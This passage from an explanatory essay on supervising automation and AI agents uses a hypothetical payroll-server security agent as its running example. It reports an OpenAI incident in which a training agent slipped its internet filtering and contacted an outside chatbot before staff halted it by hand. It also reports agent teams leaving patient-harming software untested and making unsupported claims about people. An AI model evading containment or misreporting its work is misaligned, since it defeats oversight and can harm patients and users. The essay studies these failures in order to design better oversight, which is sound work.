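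Skraaning and Jamieson addressed the main objection in a later paper, published online in 2023, where they argued that researchers define automation failure too narrowly. In a typical experiment, the automation suddenly stops or gives a wrong answer for no visible reason. Skraaning and Jamieson wanted researchers to also study systemic failures, in which the automation does what its designers intended but a faulty sensor or component misleads or blocks it. The payroll agent would fail this way if a network fault cut off the server's logs and the agent, finding no suspicious entries, reported that nothing suspicious had happened overnight. They also counted breakdowns between person and machine, such as hidden modes of operation, as automation failures. Kanaan and Donmez applied this scheme to driving research and found only two experiments with systemic failures.

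In 2024, Endsley disagreed with Wickens and colleagues about the stuck valve, which she considered representative of many automation failures, but largely agreed with their other objections. She added that the crews had met a stuck valve in every scenario and could hardly have been surprised after the first. She also interpreted the lumberjack effect as a claim about probability, which a few experiments without the effect could not refute. She cited a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents, 58% of which involved people who were out of the loop or had lost awareness. Such a list leaves out the failures that crews handled well, so it can show that the problem occurs among professionals but not how often.

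Skraaning and Jamieson replied that crews had not found the solution obvious even after several scenarios. Some never closed the block valve. They defended the awareness ratings partly by noting that an earlier eye-tracking method had agreed fairly well with an established test. But that agreement supports the eye-tracking method, not the ratings, which were a cheaper replacement for it. They also noted that none of the 15 commentaries on their paper had defended the field's usual test failures as realistic.

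Skraaning and Jamieson have the better case on the stuck valve. A supervisor has to cope with whatever stops the automation from doing its job, and an analyst whose log feed has gone silent has the same problem whether or not the agent's software is intact. The critics are right about awareness, because the ratings did not test whether operators knew the current state of the plant. The study is therefore evidence against a general rule that more automation makes people worse at handling every kind of failure, but it cannot show how crews would have responded to bad advice from the procedure system.

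Endsley's probabilistic reading is also more plausible than a universal law, but it makes the effect less useful for design. If automation only raises the chance of a poor response, the payroll company needs to know by how much, and it cannot work that out from the 2014 ranks. Wickens nevertheless presented the effect as a general principle in a 2021 talk for NASA, and added that automation can reduce the harm by showing people what it is doing.

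### Newer tests and unfamiliar users

People often miss the first automation failure and do better once they know the automation can fail, yet many experiments put several failures into one session. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) avoids this problem by using a single failure, with 192 participants in simulated air traffic control. Some participants had both a simple aid that highlighted aircraft and a more highly automated aid that failed. Reliable highlighting could help them catch the failure. If the highlighting failed too, they did worse, apparently because they had relied on it to know where to look.

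A second screen summarizing suspicious file changes could help the analyst spot a bad recommendation from the payroll agent, but only if the summary is right. If the summary and the recommendation both draw on the same incomplete log, both will be wrong, and the analyst will have more reason to look in the wrong place.

Evidence about drivers is less settled. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe mixed findings from earlier studies. Some found drivers looked away from the road much more with the automation on, and some found workload similar to that of ordinary driving.

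The question is open for generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) points out that these systems can gather information, analyse it, choose a response and carry it out, and that most of their users have no training as operators. The commentary states that researchers established effects such as the lumberjack effect only in trained operators working in bounded domains. Most of those operators were in fact students who had practised for a few hours, but the commentary is right that the domains were bounded. A student in a navigation experiment has one task and can soon tell when the computer has stopped helping, whereas someone who asks an AI agent to write a report may never find out that it failed.

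The lumberjack effect is therefore best established for novices who must take over a short, well-defined task when the automation suddenly stops. Even there, researchers know the direction of the effect better than its size. More automation plausibly improves professionals' routine performance, but it hasn't been proven to make them worse at handling failures. The experiments that didn't find this harm were few and mostly small, so they don't rule it out. A company that wants to know about its own analysts would do better to test them than to rely on existing studies. It could take the agent offline without warning in one exercise, feed it a misleading log in another, and compare the analysts' responses with those of colleagues who work with less automation.

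Neither exercise would show whether the analysts' skills were fading. To find out, the company would have to follow them for a year or more while some investigated a case by hand every shift and others left the routine cases to the agent.

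## What must a machine show and accept so that people can supervise it?

Regular practice keeps an analyst able to trace an intrusion by hand, but the company also has to build the payroll agent so that it shows which logs it skipped and lets the analyst stop it before it disconnects a second server. Some critics of levels of automation have a method for working out what to build. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) ask how a person and a machine will depend on each other in a job before deciding what to automate.

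### Depending on a machine

The method starts from capacity, the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that someone needs to do a job competently alone. Anyone who lacks part of it is dependent. Interdependence is the set of relationships through which people and machines manage such gaps, and a relationship that closes one gap can open another. A blind person may rely on a guide dog to get around, but then needs a way to control where the dog goes. Similarly, analysts who leave the overnight records to an agent need to know what it has read and how to call it off.

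Work cannot proceed unless its hard dependencies are met, while meeting its soft dependencies only makes it faster or more reliable. People often manage soft dependencies by mentioning that they are running late or that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues have the impression that great teams differ from good ones mainly in how well they do this, though they offer no measurements. Designers can easily miss soft dependencies because a machine can complete its task without them. For example, the agent can disconnect a server without telling anyone that it never found the maintenance calendar.

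These relationships require three properties. *Observability* means that others can see the relevant parts of a team member's state and of its knowledge about the team, the task and the surroundings. *Predictability* means that its actions are regular enough for others to rely on when they plan their own. *Directability* means that others can change what it does through an order, a suggestion or a timely warning. All three apply to people as well. For example, an agent that sends urgent requests to an analyst needs a way to detect that the analyst has gone home.

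Johnson and colleagues find all three missing in a field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, in which scientists worked remotely with a robot in a desert. The scientists could not watch the robot carry out commands, so they lacked the context to tell one problem from another. They also struggled to understand why it made certain decisions, and they had no authority over some actions that only the robot could perform.

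The night analyst could face the same failures. If the agent is hard to observe, its screen may show "threat contained" even though its command to disconnect the server failed. If it is hard to predict, it may cut the connection while the analyst is copying the payroll file to a clean machine. If it cannot be directed, an analyst who knows that the alarm is false cannot stop it from taking the server offline.

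Johnson and colleagues warn that showing people too much information can be as much of a problem as showing them too little. They recommend that designers provide just enough of each property to support the relationships the team needs.

### The robot and the hose

Their best illustration comes from a contest they entered, the Virtual Robotics Challenge, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Teams controlled a simulated humanoid robot from a distance, and in one task it had to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve. Recognising the hose was easy for the operator and hard for software, so the team left it to the operator. Signals took at least half a second to travel, too long for a person to help the robot keep its balance, so the team put a lot of work into the walking software.

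The team also tried to automate grasping and lifting the hose. They recorded the actions of a successful attempt and replayed them as a script. But the robot could not check its own grip, and the script gave the operator no chance to check it either. After many failures, the team let the operator play the script one step at a time, with a display of what the robot would do next. This made the robot more observable and predictable, but when a step went wrong, the operator still had to abandon the script and make a new one. The team then let the operator change, repeat or skip steps.

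In its five hose runs at the contest, the team used 50 scripts, half of which ran without intervention. In an average run, the operator paused the scripts nine times to check progress and corrected seven actions. Eight scripts failed, and the team recovered from all eight failures. This is a developer's account, not a controlled experiment, but it shows why a good display may not be enough, since the operator could see the mistake coming and still had no practical way to fix it.

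In the same runs, the team needed a control that the operator rarely used. For 99% of arm commands, the operator dragged a virtual arm into position on the screen. The other 1% moved the robot's joints directly, and without that option the team would have failed three of the five runs. A payroll company that judged controls by how often people used them might wrongly conclude that nobody needed a manual way to reconnect a server.

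Johnson's team won the contest with 52 points, against 39 for the runner-up, in a field of 26 qualifying teams. It won even though DARPA had restricted communication with the robot to encourage more autonomous designs. The result shows that close cooperation between operator and robot can compete with greater autonomy, but not how much of the win was due to the design method and how much to the team's skill at programming robots.

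### Interdependence analysis

The method behind these choices is a table that designers fill in and keep revising:

1. Break the task into parts, and list what each part requires in sensing, interpretation, decision and action.
2. List the ways the team could do each part, with one member performing it and the others supporting.
3. Rate the performer. It may be able to do the part reliably, do it but not every time, do only some of it, or not do it at all.
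4. Rate each supporter. Their help may be impossible, essential, useful for reliability or useful for speed.
5. Choose which kinds of help to support, and work out who must see what, who must foresee what, and who must be able to change what.
6. Build something that meets those needs, then go through the table again, because each new mechanism can alter the other relationships.

Johnson and colleagues demonstrate this with a robot from Fong's 2001 thesis. The robot avoids obstacles well but cannot always tell whether it could drive through one. A person can often tell, but only after seeing the obstacle, so the robot has to send a picture. Whenever it is unsure, it must also ask before going any further, then act on the answer. Fong met all these needs with a handheld screen that showed the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself.

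For the payroll server, with the agent as performer and the analyst in support, the table might look like this:

| Part of the task | Can the agent do it? | Can the analyst help? | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot unusual file changes | Reliably | No, there are too many files | Nothing for the analyst |
| Judge whether they are an attack | Not always | Yes, with facts that no log contains | The analyst sees the evidence, and a list of logs the agent did not read |
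| Weigh an outage against payday | Only in part | Yes, and the agent cannot do without it | The agent always asks before touching this server; the analyst can refuse or pick a smaller step |
| Disconnect the server | Reliably | No | The analyst can cancel until the last moment |
| Confirm that it is offline | Not always | Yes, by testing the connection from another machine | A reading of the connection that does not come from the agent |
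| Reconnect it | No, it lacks the authority | The analyst has to do it | Controls that work without the agent |

The table shows that someone must build an independent connection test and a separate reconnection control, neither of which is part of the decision.

The company should then fill in the table with the analyst as performer, where the agent might help by pointing out that the server has to send the wages at six. The company may want to support both arrangements. The robot team did so for positioning the hand, because neither the operator nor the software could do it reliably. The new mechanisms also need checking. For example, once the agent has to ask, the arrangement depends on someone being awake to answer.

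The analysis is only as accurate as the designers' ratings. If they wrongly believe that the agent can always recognise an attack, the second row will look like the first, and they will see no reason to show the analyst which logs the agent missed. The designers must also choose the mechanisms themselves, a step that Johnson and colleagues expect to remain more of an art than a science.

Coactive design also takes effort that a simple job may not justify. A company could reasonably skip the full analysis for an agent that resets forgotten passwords. Stensrud and colleagues argue that levels of automation suit simple, stable settings, where planners can divide the work in advance, and that coactive design suits complex, fast-changing ones. Their preliminary ratings, based partly on workshops with military officers, support this only in part. For a complex mission against enemy air defences,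 the researchers rated levels of automation better for coordination and coactive design better only on cost.

### More autonomy and less awareness

Before the contest, the same researchers tested what happens when an agent gains autonomy and people get no extra help in working with it. For *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (2012), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues had 24 students at Delft University of Technology each play the computer game Blocks World for Teams with a software agent as partner. Each pair searched nine rooms for coloured blocks and delivered them in a set order. The partners could not see each other, and each saw only the blocks in its current room.

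The researchers wanted to rule out the usual explanation for trouble, which is that people trust a machine that makes mistakes. So they built an agent that made none, and had it search the way most human players did. The only information it reported was that it had finished an assigned task. Every student played at four levels of autonomy:

1. The student directed each of the agent's actions, such as entering a room or picking up a block.
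2. The student gave commands that combined several actions, but still made every decision.
3. The student told the agent to find or deliver a colour, and the agent chose which rooms to search.
4. The student told the agent to achieve the goal, and the agent also chose which colour to work on and whether to search or deliver.

As autonomy rose, students found the agent less demanding to work with but harder to follow and predict. Both trends were very unlikely to be due to chance. The agent could choose a colour for itself only at the highest level, and there the two players sometimes carried blocks of the same colour, so one of them was wasting effort. The agent also got in the student's way at doorways far more often.

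The evidence on overall performance is much weaker. Average completion time improved with autonomy up to a point and then got worse, as the researchers had predicted, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). They also point out that 83% of students recorded their fastest time below the highest level, but with four levels, chance alone would produce 75%. The students lost only ten blocks in the whole experiment, five at the highest level and three at the lowest, which is too few to say much about errors.

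A later account, *RT4T*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, reports that 63% of the students thought the team at the third level had performed best, while 17% picked the fourth. Students' reasons for liking the third level included being able to anticipate the agent, and one described it as "automatic, but still have control". Some mentioned its low burden or called it the cleverest, although the fourth needed fewer commands and made more decisions by itself.

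The study therefore gives good evidence that a competent agent can become harder to work with as it gains autonomy, but little evidence that the team becomes slower. It did not include a highly autonomous agent that shared its plans, so it could not show how much sharing them would help. A message such as "fetching red" would presumably have prevented some of the duplicated work. An analyst and an agent responding to the same intrusion could send similar messages so that they don't both spend ten minutes on one account while the attacker uses another.

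### Explanations that reassure

Agents built on language models commonly produce a trace, a running record of the steps they plan, the actions they take and their stated reasons. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people can use a trace to find mistakes. Its three studies, each with 12 people, used Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent operates a web browser. The user can edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and approve actions that cannot be undone.

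The participants in the first study worked at a large technology company and already knew about AI agents. They ran three tasks at once. Excluding attempts that had technical problems or ran out of time, the participant and agent together got the wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from an aquarium pass. Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive. In the failed pizza order, the participant read and believed a trace that listed three items as added to the basket, when the basket held only two. The payroll table includes an independent connection test because an agent's report that it has done something is weaker evidence than a look at the result.

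The second study compared shorter displays of tasks the agent had finished. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary built around the task's specification. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often justified it by saying that the agent's approach was reasonable. People can easily mistake a sensible plan for a correct result, because the error may be in one badly executed step that the flowchart leaves out.

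For the third study, the researchers built a new display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They report its effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People found errors faster with it (*g* = −0.65), but their accuracy hardly changed (*g* = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (*g* = 0.85).

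The study had only 12 participants, so it cannot rule out a worthwhile gain in accuracy, and the finding on confidence needs to be replicated. Even so, the results suggest that how much users like a display and how quickly they finish can be misleading measures of its value. A night analyst who approves a mistaken disconnection in half the time and with more confidence is a worse safeguard than before.

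The payroll agent could write a fluent paragraph explaining why it suspects ransomware, and the analyst would find it reasonable whether or not it was true. The agent would give the analyst something specific to check if it stated that it was assuming nobody had scheduled maintenance, and that it had looked for the maintenance calendar but couldn't find it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues likewise want displays to include what the agent searched for without success and the sources it never opened. An agent's stated reasons may not match the process that produced its answer, so an explanation can't replace checking its assumptions and searches.

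They also noticed that people's idea of a correct answer often changed while the agent was working. This makes it hard to settle everything in the initial instructions, which is a reason to keep the agent directable even if it rarely makes mistakes.

### Stopping in time

The crudest form of direction is to tell the machine to stop. A stop button is easy to draw on a screen, but whether it prevents harm depends on a sum:

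time to notice + time to decide + time for the halt to take effect < time until the harm is done

An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 shows how the last term on the left can go wrong. An AI agent in training found a gap in the filtering that was supposed to keep it off the internet, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued until staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

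OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November, describes a central system for tracking and stopping the models in the company's research. It puts the time from a decision to intervene to the end of the model's output at no more than 35 seconds. That would have greatly shortened the September incident, but the 35 seconds start only when a person or monitoring system decides to act. The agent had been online for a quarter of an hour by the time anyone acknowledged the alert, and a faster halt would not have changed that. Limiting what an agent can reach does not depend on anyone's reaction time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November, therefore combines monitoring with sandboxes (closed environments for running models) and safeguards that block actions.

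A halt must also leave things in a safe state. OpenAI designed Control Room to stop model output if Control Room itself breaks down. This is a sensible default for a training run, where an unnecessary stop mostly wastes time and computing power. It would be doubtful for the payroll agent, because if the attack is real, stopping the agent leaves the ransomware running. The halt could also come after the agent has disabled the administrator's account but before it has disconnected the server. The engineer who could fix the problem would then be locked out while files were still being lost. The company has to decide in advance, for each step, whether a halted agent should finish it, undo it or leave it, and the analyst needs a list of what the agent has already done.

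Supervisors need a way to undo an agent's actions as well as a way to halt it. Suppose the agent mistakes new backup software for ransomware and disconnects one server a minute from 02:40. The analyst notices at 02:44, takes two minutes to decide, and uses a halt that works in 35 seconds. Seven servers are now offline. An instant halt would have saved at most one of them, and the company would still have to reconnect the rest. To do that, it needs a record of the earlier network settings and a tested way to restore them. Some actions cannot be undone. OpenAI could end the training run, but it could not take back the questions its agent had already sent.

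Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers observability by requiring output that overseers can interpret, and directability by requiring that they be able to override and halt the system. It is weaker on predictability, because an analyst can understand an agent's limits well and still not know which server it will disconnect next. The article also sets no time limit for a halt to take effect.

A law covering everything from medical devices to recruitment software could hardly set one figure for them all, but the payroll company can set its own by running a drill. It could plant a false alarm on a copy of the payroll server without warning the night shift, then time how long the analyst takes to notice the mistake, stop the agent and get the copy back online with the wages file intact.

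## How do people and machines in a team stay predictable to one another?

The students at Delft found a faultless software partner harder to predict as it gained autonomy, partly because it never reported which block it was fetching. Reporting everything would not have solved the problem. An analyst who gets a message about every log the payroll agent opens will soon stop reading the messages. Teamwork researchers have therefore tried to work out what team members need to tell each other, and when.

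### What joint activity requires

In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) use the term "joint activity" for coordination between people over time. Participants must be able to predict and direct each other, as in coactive design. They must also agree to work together and have enough common ground, meaning relevant shared knowledge, beliefs and assumptions.

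The agreement is usually tacit. It commits people to set aside some of their short-term goals, repair misunderstandings when they notice them, and signal before they drop out. For example, a driver who breaks the rules of the road to rush someone to hospital can switch on the hazard lights to warn others that the car will not behave as they expect.

Team members have to maintain their common ground. Klein and colleagues watched an Army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether a staff member had noticed it, and telephoned to check. The payroll agent has the same difficulty when it posts a warning in a channel the analyst may not be reading.

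An autopilot can compensate for ice on a wing without warning the crew until it is close to its limit. Designers usually add an alarm at a fixed threshold, but it tends to sound too early or too late. Klein and colleagues wanted machines to signal difficulty before they failed, but did not settle how a machine would detect it. They also noted that a machine that adapts to its operator can become harder for that person to predict.

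### Joint intentions

Suppose one driver is leading another home until the second driver recognises the way. Each intends to do their part and knows that the other does too. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) shows why these intentions are not enough to keep the convoy together. If the leader realises that he doesn't know where the follower lives, he can no longer do what he intended, so he can give up and drive off without her. Or the follower may stop with engine trouble, and the leader may drive on because he thinks she now knows the way. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) contrasts a convoy with ordinary traffic, which isn't teamwork even though the drivers coordinate.

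Their remedy is a duty to inform. A member who privately discovers that the shared goal is met or impossible may stop pursuing it, but must then make the discovery known to the others. The formal theory calls this a *weak goal*. For a member x and a goal p:

WG(x, p) = [¬Bel(x, p) ∧ Goal(x, ◇p)] ∨ [Bel(x, p) ∧ Goal(x, ◇MB(p))] ∨ [Bel(x, □¬p) ∧ Goal(x, ◇MB(□¬p))]

Here ◇ means "eventually", □¬p means that p will never be true, and MB stands for mutual belief. The formula covers three cases: x does not yet believe that p is true and wants it to become true, x believes that p is true and wants everyone to know, or x believes that p is impossible and wants everyone to know that. A belief is mutual when every member holds it, believes that the others hold it, believes that the others believe that everyone holds it, and so on without end.

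A team is jointly committed to p, for some reason q, when three conditions hold:

1. The members mutually believe that p is not yet true.
2. They mutually believe that they all want it to become true.
3. Until they mutually believe that p is achieved, that it is impossible or that q no longer holds, they mutually believe that each of them has p as a weak goal.

The third condition makes the members predictable. The follower can be sure that the leader is either still trying to take her home or about to tell her why he has stopped, though she cannot be sure which. She can therefore keep driving even when she loses sight of him, and she must not give up merely because she suspects that he has given up.

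Suppose the payroll company adds a second agent, which copies important files to a clean machine. The two agents and the analyst jointly commit to getting the server offline with a clean copy of the wages file saved. Their reason is that the server is under attack. The containment agent is holding off until the copy is finished. Any of them might then discover something the others don't know:

- **The goal is met.** The copying agent saves the file and finds that the server is already offline. It must tell the analyst, who is still telephoning the finance director for permission to disconnect.
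- **The goal is impossible.** The copying agent finds that the ransomware has already encrypted the wages file. If it simply moves on to another server, the containment agent will go on waiting while the attack spreads.
- **The goal is pointless.** The analyst reaches the engineer, who confirms that the file changes come from new backup software. The analyst would naturally close the alert and turn to the next one, but must first make sure that both agents know, or they will take payroll offline for nothing.

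The last case shows that the duty also applies to people. This is the case a company is most likely to overlook when it writes rules only for its agents.

A team may not be able to reach mutual belief over an unreliable channel, though Levesque and colleagues assume that it always can. The analyst needs an acknowledgement that the message arrived, the agent needs to know that the acknowledgement arrived, and so on without end. To get around this, Levesque and colleagues suggest writing an expiry time into the commitment. For example, the containment agent might agree to wait for the copy only until 02:50.

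### Agreeing on the plan

Teammates who share a goal can still choose conflicting ways to reach it. For example, two agents might both be trying to contain an attack on a server, but one leaves it running to collect evidence while the other shuts it down. *Collaborative Plans for Complex Group Action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) develops the SharedPlans theory, which requires agreement on the method as well as the goal. According to the summary in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997), a group has a full SharedPlan when its members mutually believe that they all intend the group to do the task and that they will use the same recipe, a set of steps with constraints. Each step also needs a member or subgroup with a complete plan for it. The others need not know the details, but they must believe that the plan exists and intend for the step to succeed.

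Teams rarely get this far before they start, so they usually begin with a partial plan and fill it in as they go. Intending that a colleague's step succeeds also gives members a reason to help. The copying agent would mention that it needs two more minutes, which the joint-intentions rule alone would not require because no goal has been met or become impossible. The drawback is that the agent must work out for itself what would be useful to others.

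### When a message is worth its cost

Tambe came to these theories after several failures with simulated attack helicopters. In one, the commander finished fighting and flew home alone, leaving the rest of the company at the battle position. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside and the others waited indefinitely for its report. The programmers had written a coordination plan for each situation they foresaw, but the exercises kept producing situations they hadn't foreseen.

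Tambe's replacement, STEAM, gave every pilot agent the same 283 general rules for teamwork. The rules build on joint intentions, with a hierarchy of goals that resembles a SharedPlan. The agents also had a description of how their roles combine. If a mission needed both scouts and attackers and no agent had the scouting role, the agents could infer that the mission would fail, and a suitable subgroup would volunteer to scout.

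Reporting every change would have overloaded the radio, so a STEAM agent sends a message only if

τ × C_m > C_c

where τ is the probability that the others don't already know, C_m is the cost of the confusion if they don't, and C_c is the cost of the message. The rule comes from comparing two expected results. If finishing the task is worth B to the team, sending the message yields B − C_c, and staying silent yields B − τC_m. Pilots flying in clear weather do not announce that they have reached a landmark, because everyone can see it. They do report an enemy tank that the others have probably seen, because the cost would be so high if they hadn't.

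The payroll agents could use the same calculation, measured in minutes of the analyst's time. Suppose a message takes one minute to read, and there is a 90% chance the analyst doesn't know the wages file is safe. An analyst who doesn't know would spend ten minutes copying it by hand. The expected waste is nine minutes, which is longer than the message takes to read, so the agent should send it. The agent shouldn't send a message about which log it has just opened if not knowing would waste only six seconds.

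For an event that may or may not end the task, the rule becomes

δ × τ × C_m > C_c + (1 − δ) × C_n

where δ is the probability that it does and C_n is the nuisance of a false report. When δ is low, a STEAM agent can instead warn that the goal is under threat, without telling everyone to stop.

In Tambe's tests, a "cautious" team that always communicated and a team using the rule both completed the helicopter attack, but the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. A "reckless" team that communicated only when the stakes were high got stuck on the way. In a transport mission, the reckless team succeeded with one or two messages, but went wrong when Tambe delayed some of the helicopters.

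These were teams of software agents, and τ is the hardest part of the rule to apply to people. STEAM assumes that teammates in the same place see the same things. But an analyst may not have read an alert on the screen, which is why the brigade commander telephoned. Programmers also had to supply the costs, which STEAM graded only as low, medium or high.

### Calling a play or inviting bids

Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed a simpler way for people to share a plan with machines, borrowed from sport. A *play* is a named plan that everyone has learned beforehand. The person calls the play, adjusts any details that seem to need it, and leaves the rest to the machines. The payroll company might have a play called "isolate and preserve", in which one agent copies the wages file, another disconnects the server when the copy is done, and the analyst warns finance. On payday the analyst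 could call the play but leave the connection to the bank open until six.

The contract net, which Reid Smith published in 1980, divides work through something like a tender. A manager announces a task, the abilities it requires and a deadline for bids. Agents that are free and able send bids, the manager awards the task to the best bidder, and the winner reports back. The company could use this to find which agent has the spare capacity to copy the wages file fastest.

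A play makes the sequence of actions predictable, so the analyst and each agent know that the copy comes before the disconnection. A play fails when the attack is unlike anything in the playbook, or when the analyst mistakes it for something familiar and calls the wrong play. Someone also has to be available to call the play. With a contract net, nobody can predict who will win a task. Once it is awarded, the team knows who is responsible for it but not how they will do it. A contract net copes well when an agent fails, because the manager can announce the task again.

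Bidding works badly when tasks affect each other. If the manager awards the copying to one agent and the disconnection to another, the second may disconnect the server before the first finishes copying. Bidding also relies on agents to estimate their own ability accurately. For the payroll server, the order of the steps matters more than who carries them out, so a play suits the job better. The company could still use bidding within the play to choose which agent makes the copy.

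### A synthetic pilot in a human crew

Members of good human teams rarely have to ask for information, because their teammates offer it first. Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, tested whether a machine could take part in this kind of teamwork. Their crews of three flew a simulated drone and communicated by text chat. The navigator told the pilot about the next target, the pilot and the photographer agreed on a height and speed, and the photographer reported whether the picture was good.

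*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compares three team configurations using thirty crews, each of which flew five missions of up to 40 minutes. The pilot was a computer model of human cognition in ten crews, a novice in another ten, and an experimenter who requested and passed on information according to a script in the remaining ten.

| Average result | Synthetic pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
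|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

Crews with the synthetic pilot did about as well overall as crews with a novice, with no statistically significant difference in mission scores. But the synthetic-pilot crews handled each target less efficiently, and their scores fell over the five missions. The synthetic pilot also stopped interacting in four missions, and the researchers estimated the missing scores.

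Crews with the synthetic pilot gave the fewest updates and repeated their requests most often, which partly supports Cooke and colleagues' conclusion that these crews asked for information more than they offered it. But they asked about each other's status only about five or six times a mission, less than the other crews did. Unlike in the other crews, these questions did not decline with practice. In the novices' crews, they fell from about 14 to 7, presumably because members had learned to offer the information before being asked.

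The expert's crews show what well-timed information might achieve, but the expert, who was the experimenter, was also better at flying, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The synthetic pilot's language was also limited, and the researchers had to give its crewmates a template for writing to it. A current language model would understand ordinary messages, but it is unclear whether it would offer the right information at the right time.

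### Teams of language models

Two studies from 2026 looked at what happens when language-model agents work together without people. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on Anthropic's Claude models to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 a patient, but it was impossible to do both. The researchers compared the compromise that a single agent chose with the one chosen by a team of nine agents, made up of a project manager and eight coders.

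The team's software usually caught fewer cases, and with Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the gap was 59 percentage points. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, the same model had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Someone who had tested the model alone could not have predicted either result.

On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished software, to notice that it would harm patients, or to try to fix it when they did notice. Controlling for these three behaviours removed 84% of the single agent's advantage. The researchers attribute the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which coders kept to their own assignments and left the whole to someone else. The analysis is correlational, and the same explanation fitted the news task much less well. It still suggests that when team members predictably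 keep to their roles, the finished work may go unchecked.

Neither peer review nor a group chat reliably closed the gap. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and put one coder in charge of the whole system's safety, with the power to change anyone's work. In STEAM's terms, the team had lacked a role that its goal depended on.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave agents a weaker reason to cooperate, since each served a different person. The agents all drew on something shared, such as a computing budget or a group food order. Teams did worse overall than a single agent serving everyone. When they shared a computing budget, many agents never acted. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion that acted fell from 66% to 10% with one model and from 82% to 25% with another. Adding a leader improved results at every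 team size.

The group orders show that sending a message does not ensure that the recipient will act on it. One person had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. In at least 94% of completed orders, the agent placing the order had been sent that request by another agent or already served that person. But when that agent committed to the order, the request was in its context, the text it was working from, only 47% to 67% of the time. STEAM's calculation treats a message as known once an agent has sent it, and here that assumption often failed. Agents honoured the request in 56% to 68% of orders when it was in their context, and in 19% to 36% when it was not.

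More communication did not always help. In a simulated clinic, agents based on one model had to book urgent patients and rebook the patients this displaced. They did both 81% of the time when they could not message each other, and 70% when they could. Teams that could not message still shared patient notes, which gave them some common ground.

Agents built on the same model can also be too alike. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) attributes the agents' persistent avoidance of the less-crowded road to identical models reacting to the same information. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) found that groups of nine agents wasted less of a shared resource when each received a different number as input than when all received the same one. Knowing exactly how a teammate will react is of little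 use without a way to divide the work. For example, if three copies of a payroll agent see the same alert, each may decide to copy the same file.

### Commitments that nobody can inspect

In STEAM, a team goal is part of the program that selects an agent's actions, so an agent with the goal of scouting ahead scouts until one of the conditions for stopping is met. A language-model agent, however, can write "I will wait for the copy to finish" and then issue the command to disconnect, because nothing in the model guarantees that the sentence controls the command. A teammate may therefore be relying on a sentence that has no effect on what the agent does.

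Neither Srinivasan and colleagues nor Paliskara and colleagues measured how often agents' announced plans matched their next actions. The closest evidence in *Worse Together* is discouraging. Claude Opus 5, acting as judge, found that in more than half of the group orders by Claude teams, an agent had made a claim about a person that the agent's information did not support. In the clinic, agents sometimes had every fact that made a patient urgent but did not book the patient that day. However, these agents had never agreed on a shared goal, so they were not breaking a joint commitment.

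The formal models therefore cannot be trusted as descriptions of such agents, but they remain useful as specifications. Tambe presented them as guides for designing agents. A company can decide what a committed team member would do and then have ordinary software enforce it. Paliskara and colleagues did this with a check that blocked an agent from placing an order while it had unread messages. When they reran orders that had previously failed, 73% of one model's orders and 62% of another's honoured the request with the check, compared with 46% and 30% without it.

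The payroll company could put the same check on the disconnect command, so that the containment agent cannot use it without reading the analyst's latest message. The agent could still ignore the message, as the agents in the group orders often ignored requests they had in front of them. For the wages file, the company needs a lock on the server's connection that the copying agent releases when it has finished. The lock should also expire after a few minutes. Otherwise, if the copying agent crashes, the containment agent will wait for it as the helicopters waited for their scout.

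## When should a machine act, ask or wait?

When the lock on the payroll server's connection expires, the containment agent has to disconnect the server, ask the analyst or wait longer. If it acts alone, it may be wrong. If it asks, it takes the analyst away from other work, an attack may keep doing damage until the analyst answers, and the answer may also be wrong. A designer can compare the options by their expected loss, calculated by multiplying the loss from each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, credit Horvitz with advocating this kind of reasoning in 1999.

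### The payroll server in numbers

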